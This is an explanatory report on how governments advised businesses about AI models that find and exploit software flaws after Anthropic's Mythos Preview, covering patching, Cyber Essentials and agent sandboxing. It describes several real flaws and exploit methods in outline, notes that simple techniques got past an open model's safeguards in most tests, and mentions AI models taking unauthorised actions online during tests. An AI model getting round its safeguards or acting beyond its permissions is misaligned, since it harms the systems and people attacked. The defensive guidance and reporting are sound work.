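# Government guidance to businesses on cyber risks from AI models that find software vulnerabilities

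## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what changed in April 2026

Since April 2026 governments have been telling companies how to protect themselves from AI models that find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic, an American AI developer, prompted this advice by announcing a model that it said could do this work better than all but the most skilled people. Eight days later two British ministers responded with an open letter to business leaders, Kendall and Jarvis's *AI cyber threats* (2026), and cyber security agencies in several countries have issued their own advice. Most of this guidance is advisory, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. People disagree about whether governments should rely more on binding duties, which are enforced by regulators, courts or fines, or should place responsibility on the makers of the software and the AI.

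Much of the advice is about shortening the time between when someone could first use a flaw against a company and when that company fixes it.

### From discovery to attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner did not intend. In November 2024 an automated testing tool, Syzkaller, found one in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The flaw was in ipset, a component that stores lists of internet addresses for firewalls. When a user adds a block of addresses to a list, ipset checks that the address given is within the list's range, then rounds it down to the start of its block. After rounding, it checks the upper limit again but not the lower one. An attacker can therefore choose an address that rounds down to one below the range, which makes the kernel change bits of memory that don't belong to the list.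 Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trace the flaw in detail in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They work at Anthropic and produced much of the public technical record on the new model.

Whoever finds a software flaw customarily tells the maker first and the public later. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, encourages finders to contact the maker directly, and acts as coordinator if that fails. Britain's NCSC recommends in its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit v2* that companies set up a dedicated email address or web form so that reports reach someone who can act on them. Finders often set a deadline so that a slow maker can't put off dealing with a report indefinitely. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days plus a further 45.

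The maker then writes a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. Publicly catalogued vulnerabilities also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Publishing the patch protects the customers who install it, but it also shows attackers where to look. Carlini and colleagues write that "the patch itself is a roadmap to the bug". Linux code and patches are public, and the fix for the ipset flaw has to add the missing check on the lower limit, so anyone who reads it can work out which input the old code failed to block. With closed products, attackers can compare the program before and after the update.

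An attacker who has located a flaw still needs an exploit to get in. An exploit is code or a sequence of steps that makes use of a vulnerability. Writing one from a patch has usually taken a skilled researcher days or weeks, and companies have benefited from that delay. A company's exposure window is the time between when a flaw can be exploited and when the company has fixed it. The window varies a good deal between companies because each installs patches on its own schedule.

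To test what happens when the delay shrinks, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of these exploits used the ipset flaw to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. Another, which combined several flaws, took under a day and cost under $2,000. However, the exploits that Anthropic published need a permission that most hardened machines do not grant, and in a few cases the model consulted walkthroughs that other people had already put online.

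Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability before the software's maker has a fix for it. Such a vulnerability is called a zero-day, and prompt patching can't help until the fix exists. Anthropic uses the term more loosely, for any flaw the maker did not know about, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and the thousands of "zero-days" in its announcement are zero-days in this looser sense. *Cyber Security*, the NCSC's guidance on vulnerability management, attributes most incidents to publicly disclosed flaws. Yet most of the 15 flaws that the NCSC and partner agencies listed as the most routinely exploited in 2023 had begun as zero-days, up from fewer than half in the 2022 list, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC cyber warning over zero-day vulnerabilities*. Both findings can be true, because attackers can first use a flaw as a zero-day against a few valuable targets and then keep using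 it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

### Finding flaws before and after frontier models

Before language models, experts found flaws by reading code, which was slow, or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. When fuzzers first came into wide use, some people feared they would help attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers, but they also became a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will likewise become one eventually, after a rough transition.

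Fuzzing works blind, though, and a case from FFmpeg shows what it can miss. FFmpeg is a library that nearly every major video service relies on. It divides each video frame into slices, numbers them, and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture, with the number 65,535 standing for "no owner". Real frames have a handful of slices. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice gets the number 65,535, the decoder mistakes blank entries for that slice's territory, and it writes outside its own memory. The flaw sat there for 16 years, and automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anyone who reads the code and understands what the number stands for can spot the collision, and Mythos Preview did. (It is a modest flaw all the same. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard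 to turn into a working exploit.)

Other flaws never cause a crash. A login page that admits the wrong person still runs normally, and a fuzzer has no access to the rule it breaks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a later experiment in which Anthropic tested its models on 21 of these logic bugs, giving them the faulty code but not the fix. Claude Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, found 11 of them by reading the code and none by helping to run a fuzzer. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of that rise, since the newer models could recall most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024 without seeing any code. On the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five. The models therefore seem to have got better at reading code, but nine bugs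 are too few to say reliably by how much.

To find flaws with Mythos Preview, researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Before the search, the model scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain one (a file that handles raw data from the internet scores high). Separate copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the most promising. Each copy reads the code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess, and repeats until it reports no bug or writes one up with a demonstration. A final copy filters out trivial reports. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including a 27-year-old one that lets a remote attacker crash the machine.

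Mythos Preview's main advance was in turning flaws into working exploits. Automated tools have found flaws for decades, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* pointed out in April, but turning those flaws into exploits has always slowed attackers down. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws, yet it turned those it had found in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same test, which left out the sandbox that would help contain such an attack in a real browser.

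Its clearest result is a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, now catalogued as CVE-2026-4747. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copies data from an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but checks only that the data stay within a limit of 400. An attacker can use the excess data to take over the machine. The model's attack code was more than 1,000 bytes long, but each message had room for only 200, so the model split the code across six messages. Together, they add the attacker's key to the list of keys that can be used to log in as administrator. No one helped the model after the initial request. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

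Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from exploiting any of them that way, even after several thousand scans. All of its successful Linux exploits started from an existing account on the machine.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. The company claimed to have found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It said it found nearly all of them without human steering. Outsiders could check little of this at the time. Fewer than 1% of the flaws had a patch, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of some of its reports. The hashes will let anyone confirm later that Anthropic had a given report in April, but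 not that the report is correct.

Reviewers hired by Anthropic gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and from this the company projected more than a thousand further critical flaws. Since it sends its most severe finds to reviewers first, those 198 may not resemble the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided one early check from outside the company. It found Mythos Preview substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before, as Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders.

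Anthropic decided against a general release of the model. It expected other developers to reach similar abilities soon and thought attackers might have the advantage in the short term if AI companies released such models carelessly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to combine separate flaws into a complete attack. The law firm Fisher Phillips noted in *6 Cybersecurity Steps You Should Take After Anthropic's Claude Mythos Offers Glimpse* that no leading AI company had so publicly held back a model over safety concerns in nearly seven years.

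Anthropic gave selected defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants pay for usage after the credits run out. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations.

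Some of the participants later reported a larger number, at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The article adds that Anthropic has not published how severe these flaws were or what share has been fixed. The share fixed matters more than the total, because a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still open to attack. Each fix also becomes another patch for customers to install. In May, the NCSC warned of a coming "patch wave", its name for a surge of urgent updates caused by AI finding many old flaws at once, as The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*.

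Stronger models had followed by December 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with guardrails against hacking, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic releases 'safe' version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). In November it released Mythos 5.2 to selected partners. The new version finds 14.4% more vulnerabilities than its predecessor on Anthropic's internal test, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug*. The same month, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. Its researchers had used the model to find 81 new Firefox flaws, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated them as high severity. By OpenAI's own count, the researchers also used the model to write exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them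 previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

Limited release gives defenders extra time only while attackers have nothing comparable, and that period was short. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI that anyone can download, could also build complete exploits on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu AI, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities twelve days earlier.

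### Who can advise and who can compel

Several public bodies in this field have no authority over the companies they address. AISI and CAISI are government AI safety institutes that test advanced AI models. The NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), advise organisations that might be attacked.

| Body | Place in government | What it does here | Power over private companies |
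|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | UK; part of the intelligence agency GCHQ | Publishes guidance and alerts organisations to signs of attack | Advice only |
| AISI | UK; part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Tests what AI models can do | None; it tests by agreement with developers |
| CISA | US; part of the Department of Homeland Security | Publishes guidance and warnings | Mostly advice; it can give orders to federal civilian agencies |
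| CAISI | US; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Tests what AI models can do | None; it tests by agreement with developers |
| Sector regulators | For example the UK's Financial Conduct Authority | Advise the companies in their sector and enforce its rules | Can compel and fine, within the limits of their statutes |

CISA's position is shifting somewhat. Fisher Phillips told clients after the April announcement that federal rules under a statute known as CIRCIA would soon require companies in critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Regulators do not always use their powers. Kendall and Jarvis promised businesses in regulated sectors further "advice" from their regulators, but such advice is binding only when a rule backs it.

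## What governments tell companies to do

In their open letter of 15 April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis asked British business leaders to discuss cyber risk in the boardroom, get a basic security certificate, follow the NCSC's advice, and sign up for its free alerts. None of these requests is specific to AI. The ministers wrote that companies should take "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

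They expect AI to let more people carry out serious attacks, because finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it used to take rare expertise. They also cite AISI's estimate that the models' abilities are doubling faster than before. But they say most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses, such as outdated software and weak passwords, and that attackers target the weakest defences. If that stays true, AI will mostly lead to more attacks on weaknesses that companies already know how to fix. This reasoning doesn't cover zero-days, though the NCSC's more technical advice, which followed in May, partly addresses them.

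### The requests in the open letter

Kendall and Jarvis want any board that hasn't recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting, and regularly after that. They point directors to the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which the government published in April 2025 for medium and large organisations. The code covers risk management, strategy, people, incident planning and oversight. Directors who follow it decide how much risk the company will accept and who answers for it, and they check that the agreed measures are in place. The ministers also want companies to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident, and to consider how insurance could help them recover. Small businesses can use a simpler tool, the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit.

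The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, in *Are you ready for the patch wave*, tells boards to treat patching as a way of managing business risk and not simply as IT maintenance. One reason to involve directors is that fast patching can disrupt the business. An update may need a restart or break another program, and an IT team usually can't decide on its own to take the payment system offline.

The certificate is Cyber Essentials, which a company called IASME runs for the NCSC. To get it, a business needs five technical controls in place.

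| Control | What the company does | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Blocks incoming internet connections unless the business needs them | Outsiders reaching services meant only for staff |
| Secure configuration | Removes software and accounts it doesn't use, and changes default passwords | Break-ins through features nobody needs or passwords anyone can look up |
| Security update management | Uses only software that its maker still supports, and installs high-risk and critical updates within 14 days of release | Attacks on flaws that already have a patch |
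| User access control | Gives each person an account with only the access they need, and requires a second proof of identity for cloud services | One stolen password opening up the whole company |
| Malware protection | Runs anti-malware software, or allows only approved programs to run | Malicious programs running on the company's devices |

Only security update management shortens the exposure window. The other controls limit what an attacker can reach, or what an attacker can do after getting in, so they also help somewhat against zero-days. For example, a firewall that blocks outside connections to a company's file-sharing server would stop an attack from the internet using the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, even before a patch existed, but it wouldn't stop someone already on the company's network.

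The operators of Cyber Essentials tightened the scheme on 27 April. A company that misses the 14-day limit for patching now fails the assessment automatically, according to Ingeniotech's *Cyber Essentials Vulnerability Management*. TechRadar's *Cyber Essentials is no longer a tick-box exercise*, written by a supplier, describes a slightly softer rule that gives companies one chance to fix the problem and prove that the fix worked. The limit itself predates the update. An earlier questionnaire, reproduced in *Key Component 5* by the security company Tenable, asked companies whether they installed critical updates within 14 days, although ITPro's *What businesses need to know about the update to Cyber Essentials* (2026) describes the limit as a reduction in the time allowed. Companies must also turn on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone)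 for every cloud service that offers it.

In Anthropic's Linux tests, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit for a known flaw in under a day. A company that takes the full fourteen days the certificate allows can therefore meet its requirements and still be open to attack for most of that time.

Kendall and Jarvis would like companies to require their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials as well. IASME has built a tool for checking which suppliers hold the certificate, according to *Same warnings, same threats, bigger consequences* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Small organisations that get the certificate receive free cyber insurance. The ministers point large organisations to the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework, which describes the results that a company's security should achieve. The NCSC wrote it mainly for operators of essential services.

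The alerts come from Early Warning. A company registers its internet addresses and domain names, and the NCSC tells it when there are signs of an attack on its network. The service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises in the year to August 2026, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. The attacker may already be inside the network by the time a company is notified, but the company can still use the notice to limit the damage.

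### Preparing for the patch wave

On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, published more specific advice in *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*. He starts with technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when organisations put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people with AI tools can now exploit that backlog quickly and at scale, so he expects a "forced correction" across open-source software, commercial products and online services, Computer Weekly reported. That correction would bring the wave of patches.

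He recommends patching internet-facing systems first, then working inwards to cloud services and machines on the company's own premises, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. The NCSC's annual report gives some support for this order. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, attacks on public-facing applications or attacks on remote services. The last two go through systems that outsiders can reach. To follow the order, a company has to know what it owns and which parts are reachable from the internet, and many companies don't have a complete list.

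The NCSC also wants companies to update by default, which means installing updates automatically unless someone has a reason to hold them back. Many companies instead wait until someone approves an update. SQ Magazine notes that the advice also covers embedded devices, the small computers inside equipment such as cameras and door controllers. Where the technology allows, companies should use hot patching, which updates a running program without restarting it.

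Companies should rank fixes by risk for systems that can't update automatically, according to the summary of the advice in CyberMaterial's *AI accelerates vulnerability discovery*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"* mentions one method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). Staff work through a short decision tree, asking among other things whether attackers are already using the flaw, how exposed the system is, and how much harm a successful attack would do. They use the answers to decide whether to act at once or wait for the next scheduled update. A severity score alone would give a flaw the same urgency on a public website as on a machine that nobody outside the building can reach.

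On the same day, the NCSC reissued its longer guidance on vulnerability management as version 2.1, according to SQ Magazine. The 2024 version had five principles, which the company Nucleus Security turned into a checklist: update by default, identify assets, prioritise vulnerabilities, own the risks of not updating, and review the process regularly. Owning the risk means that the organisation knowingly accepts the consequences of not installing an update, rather than leaving the decision to whoever runs the machine.

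The 2024 version also suggested routine updates within five days for internet-facing services, a week for operating systems and applications, and 14 days for internal systems, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. Cyber Essentials, the government's certification scheme, allows 14 days for all three, so a certified company could take almost three times as long to update its public website as the government's experts had advised.

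Updating quickly has risks. In 2024, the NCSC reminded readers to test updates on their own systems and to consider installing them in stages, so that a faulty one doesn't break everything at once. Updates can also be malicious, and a company that installs every new version within minutes would install those too. New Zealand's NCSC has warned about Shai-Hulud, malware that attackers used to compromise major open-source packages.

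Prompt patching does not help with software that its maker no longer supports, or with older industrial equipment that may not tolerate changes. The Cyber Essentials rules require companies to remove unsupported software or cut it off from the internet. In *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's NCSC singles out legacy systems, industrial control systems and administrators' login pages to take off the internet where possible. If a system has to stay online, the company should add compensating controls, such as allowing only certain addresses to connect. In a podcast with Wilson and Gray, *NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"* (2026), Whitehouse argued that faster patching will not be enough on its own, and that organisations will also need fewer systems facing the internet and better decisions about how they build their networks.

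For attacks that get through, the NCSC recommends better detection and "observability", which means collecting enough information from machines and networks to see what an intruder is doing. Containment limits how far the intruder can go. If a company divides its network into sections, someone who takes over the public web server can't simply move on to the payroll database. These measures don't depend on knowing about the flaw in advance, so they are the advice most relevant to zero-days. They take more work than turning on automatic updates, and a small company may have nobody to watch the alerts.

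Whitehouse also asked software makers to use memory-safe programming languages and containment technologies, because patching alone won't deal with the backlog. Memory-safe languages prevent a program from writing outside the memory it has set aside, which is the mistake behind the flaws in both FFmpeg and FreeBSD.

The NCSC's tone became more urgent over the year, but its advice changed little. In November, its news release *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI-assisted attacks and called for urgent investment. In December, the agency warned that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The article, written by an employee of a company that sells Cyber Essentials certification, said that none of the accompanying advice was new and that the NCSC wanted companies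 to follow it faster.

### Using AI to search one's own code

A company that writes its own software could use the new models to find flaws in it before an attacker does. The NCSC is cautious about this. In *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*, published on 11 May 2026, it first asks what the company hopes to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency argues that finding flaws doesn't make a company safer by itself, and can make things worse if nobody has the time or the process to fix them. The agency also says that for most organisations, patching known flaws and controlling access matter more than looking for zero-days.

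The agency supports this with figures for 2025. More than 40,000 flaws received CVE numbers that year, while CISA added about 400 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Only about 40 of those were zero-days when first attacked. That is roughly one exploited flaw for every hundred numbered, so a team that works through the whole list in order will spend most of its time on flaws nobody uses. The figures are a limited guide to the future because CISA can list only the attacks that someone has noticed, and the count comes from the year before Mythos Preview. If models make exploits easier to write, attackers may use a larger share of the flaws.

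The first risk for companies that check their code with an AI model is leakage, because using a model over the internet sends the source code to somebody else's computers. The NCSC tells companies to find out how long the provider keeps the data, where its machines are, and which countries' laws apply there. New Zealand's NCSC adds that the code may contain intellectual property, or information that the company must protect under a contract.

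A model that can run commands may delete or change something by accident, so New Zealand's NCSC recommends giving it a separate service account with only the permissions it needs, ideally in a test environment with no access to live systems. The model should also work inside a sandbox, an isolated space from which it can't reach anything else. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* describes similar interim advice from Britain's NCSC on AI agents in general. The British agency wants organisations to be able to stop an agent immediately and to make its activity easy for outsiders to trace back to them. In August, after AI models had carried out unauthorised actions on the open internet during tests, Whitehouse said in an NCSC statement that detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough.

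Both agencies want people to check what the models report. The NCSC suggests starting with the parts of the company's systems that outsiders can reach and using both AI and human reviewers to verify each result. New Zealand's NCSC tells companies to filter out false alarms, rank what is left, and fix the underlying cause. For instance, if a model finds the same mistake in three places, the programmers should change whatever led them to make it so that they don't repeat it.

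### The UK government's own trials

The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine public organisations used frontier models to search government code for vulnerabilities. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ran the sessions with specialists from AISI.

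The teams built their own tools. One team set up a chain of six AI agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding that a backup mechanism was in place. A team member then checked every line by hand. Another team began with conventional scanners and gave their output to a model as leads. The model read the source code and worked out whether several small weaknesses could combine into one attack. A third department wrote five sets of reusable instructions, based on an audit of hundreds of services, so that others could repeat the search.

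The most detailed example in the government's account is a flaw in the automation behind an important digital service. The service's developers kept their code on GitHub, a website where outsiders can propose changes to a project and where events in the project can start jobs automatically. GitHub normally holds back jobs triggered by a stranger's proposed change, but this job ran whenever anyone commented on a proposed change, so the protection didn't apply. The job copied text from the comment into its settings and ran it as a command. With the right comment, a stranger could have run code on the machine, stolen the passwords and access tokens stored there, and perhaps used them to approve changes to the service. A fuzzer, which tests software by feeding it random or malformed input, would probably have missed the flaw.

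The teams produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The government says it fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The £13,000 excludes the time people spent building the tools and checking the results, which probably cost more. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) calls the findings vulnerabilities, but departments already knew about some of these weaknesses and had protected against them. The government hasn't said how many were both new and exploitable.

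The teams also worked under easier conditions than most companies would. They searched only code that had passed checks and that the government had already published, so they could send it to an AI provider with little further review. A bank or a hospital supplier with private code would first have to address the risk of leaks. The government plans a second phase that includes closed code.

Its staff found that the way a team set up the search mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models slightly behind the frontier scanned code about as well as frontier models. A company therefore doesn't need access to a restricted model such as Mythos Preview to get started, and neither does an attacker who only wants to find flaws. The staff also found that models report possible flaws much faster than people can check them. Badly planned searches wasted money on unimportant code and left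 already stretched security teams with more to review.

A separate government service scans the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies for around 1,000 types of weakness, alerts the body concerned, and follows up until the problem is fixed. The median time to fix weaknesses in domain names fell from nearly two months to eight days, according to Help Net Security's *UK reduces cyberattack fix times from two months to eight days* (2026). For other weaknesses it fell from 53 days to 32. Both times are still longer than the five days the NCSC had suggested to companies for internet-facing systems, although the comparison is rough because some of the weaknesses are faulty settings rather than missing updates.

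### How other governments' advice compares

Other governments start with much the same basics. Singapore's cyber agency published its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the same day as the British letter, and New Zealand's NCSC followed a week later with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) also issued advice in April. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre published *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (2026) on 1 May in response to a growing number of enquiries. In June the agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly appealed to leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

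| Source and date in 2026 | Audience | Main requests | What is distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK ministers, 15 April | Business leaders | Board attention, Cyber Essentials, NCSC advice and Early Warning | Asks companies to get a certificate |
| Singapore, 15 April | Organisations and their technical staff | Patch serious flaws on internet-facing systems, turn on multi-factor authentication, remove unneeded access | Separates immediate steps from longer-term ones |
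| Australia, April | Organisations | Check core controls, patch promptly, expose fewer systems, consider AI for defence | Warns against relying on attackers being many months behind |
| New Zealand, 23 April and 18 June | Senior leaders and network defenders | Patch often, expose fewer systems, question suppliers, control any use of AI | Tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in |
| UK's NCSC, 1 May | All organisations, including software makers | Update by default, start with internet-facing systems, improve detection | Expects a surge of patches |
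| Switzerland, 1 May | Public bodies, businesses and the public | Understand what AI can and can't do in vulnerability management | Answers questions that the agency had received |
| Five Eyes agencies, 22 June | Business and technology leaders | Patch faster, tighten access, prepare for incidents | Six agency heads speak jointly |

Singapore's advice is the most practical of these for a company deciding what to do right away. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore tells companies to find every development and test system reachable from the internet, and to disconnect any that they can't protect with strict access controls. Companies often set up such systems for a short project and forget about them. The agency also tells them to remove dormant accounts, fix cloud settings that are too permissive, and turn on protection against floods of traffic that would knock a service offline. It leaves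 slower work, such as dividing up networks and speeding up the approval of patches, for later. It says that attackers with AI can exploit a newly published flaw within hours, in which case even the British five-day limit would be slow.

New Zealand's NCSC goes further, saying organisations "should assume that they will be compromised", because zero-days are hard to prevent or detect and AI leaves less time to patch the flaws that become public. A company that assumes this would put more of its budget into watching for suspicious behaviour, keeping backups that work and practising its response. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledge that companies can't prevent every incident, but they give much more space to prevention. By June the two countries' advice was closer, with the Five Eyes agencies, including Britain's, telling leaders that "breaches will occur", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Top Intel Agencies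 Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*.

The same New Zealand guidance covers purchased software more fully than the British letter does. It tells companies to ask suppliers how they handle vulnerabilities, and to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each program. When someone announces a flaw in an open-source library, a company with such a list can look up where it uses the library instead of waiting for each supplier to tell it.

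Governments also differ over whether companies should use AI themselves. As a longer-term measure, Singapore recommends AI tools that continuously scan for flaws and faulty settings. ASD suggests that organisations consider how AI could help them find and protect weak systems. The British and New Zealand agencies are more wary of using AI to search source code, and want companies to have a working process for fixing flaws first. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because scanning a network for known weaknesses is an older and safer practice than using a model to look for unknown ones in private code.

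Governments also gave different impressions of how soon attackers would catch up. Singapore's agency said in April that it had no indication that anyone had misused the new abilities. The same month, ASD pointed out that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap models that anyone can download, and said it was no longer safe to assume that hostile actors would be many months behind. These statements could both be true. By September, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could build complete exploits, so the lag for this task, which is harder than finding vulnerabilities, had been about five months at most.

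The joint statement in June said frontier models would transform attack and defence within "months", "not years". The six signatories included the heads of cyber security at CISA and the US National Security Agency, according to SecurityBrief UK. They described cyber security as "a core business risk and leadership responsibility", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Their advice was less detailed than Singapore's or New Zealand's. It asked leaders for faster patching, stronger access controls and readiness for incidents, according to Digital Watch's *Five Eyes agencies urge action on AI cyber risk*. The statement's value probably lies more in who signed it than in its advice, since boards that ignore their own IT departments may listen to five governments together.

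This guidance is only advice, but ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) says that a breach can lead to regulatory penalties under other rules. In the United States, CISA was considering a three-day deadline for federal agencies to patch flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine, which cited Reuters. The deadline would not bind most private companies.

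## The case for advice and voluntary commitments

The British government wants most companies to improve their security voluntarily. A week after the open letter, Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, told the industry that the government's role is to set the standard, share intelligence, and provide support and guidance. He said no government can "substitute for the decisions" that each business must make. He called basic cyber hygiene "no longer optional", but he announced no penalty for companies that neglect it.

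In the United States, Donald Trump's administration generally dislikes regulation. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it he credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and makes it US policy to work with private companies to protect their systems.

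Much of the industry is comfortable with this approach. In *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the British technology trade body techUK pointed to existing standards and urged business leaders to stop treating the risk as abstract. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, went further in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), saying of an American government scheme for sorting reports of software flaws, "There's no need for the government to step in here." Security firms have commercial interests on both sides of this debate, because rules can force customers to buy their products, while a free government service may compete with them.

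### Why advise rather than compel

Advice is quick to issue. Jarvis told his audience that "we cannot fight a machine-speed threat with human-speed bureaucracy". The ministers' letter and the NCSC's guidance on the patch wave both came out within a month of the Mythos Preview announcement. By contrast, the British government had drafted the core of its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill by 2022, but enforcement will probably not begin until 2028, according to Martin's *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (2026).

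However, Cyber Essentials set its 14-day limit for critical updates well before Mythos Preview, so a government that wanted to make the limit compulsory had time to pass a law. Speed matters more for warnings about a flaw that attackers have just started to use, and few people would want to wait for legislation before sending those.

Rules can also go out of date. If Parliament had put that limit into law in 2024, it would already be too slow for Mythos Preview, and some companies would have seen no reason to go faster than the law required. Guidance is easier to change. The government can revise its main voluntary scheme, the Cyber Resilience Pledge, every 12 months, as it explains in *Frequently asked questions* (2026).

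This is a good argument against putting a number of days into a statute, but a weaker one against binding duties in general, because lawmakers can require a result and let a regulator work out the details. New York's financial regulator, for example, did not need a new law to recommend that the companies it supervises review whether their patching timelines are still fast enough, a recommendation described in Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

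Supporters of voluntary schemes also argue that companies share more information about attacks when they can't be punished for it. Sharing lets other companies learn from an attack without having to suffer one themselves. A business that has just lost its customers' data may not want to describe its mistakes to a body that could fine it for them, and the NCSC can't fine anyone. In the United States, Congress tried to remove this fear with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits the legal risks for companies that share information about threats. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State calls this a "bet" on voluntary sharing (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*).

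Britain's experience with ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment, is less encouraging. More than 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware attacks in the past year, but the government believes that significant cases go unreported. It now plans to make reporting compulsory for medium and large companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. The government could keep some of the trust that voluntary sharing relies on if it required companies to report attacks but didn't fine them for having been attacked.

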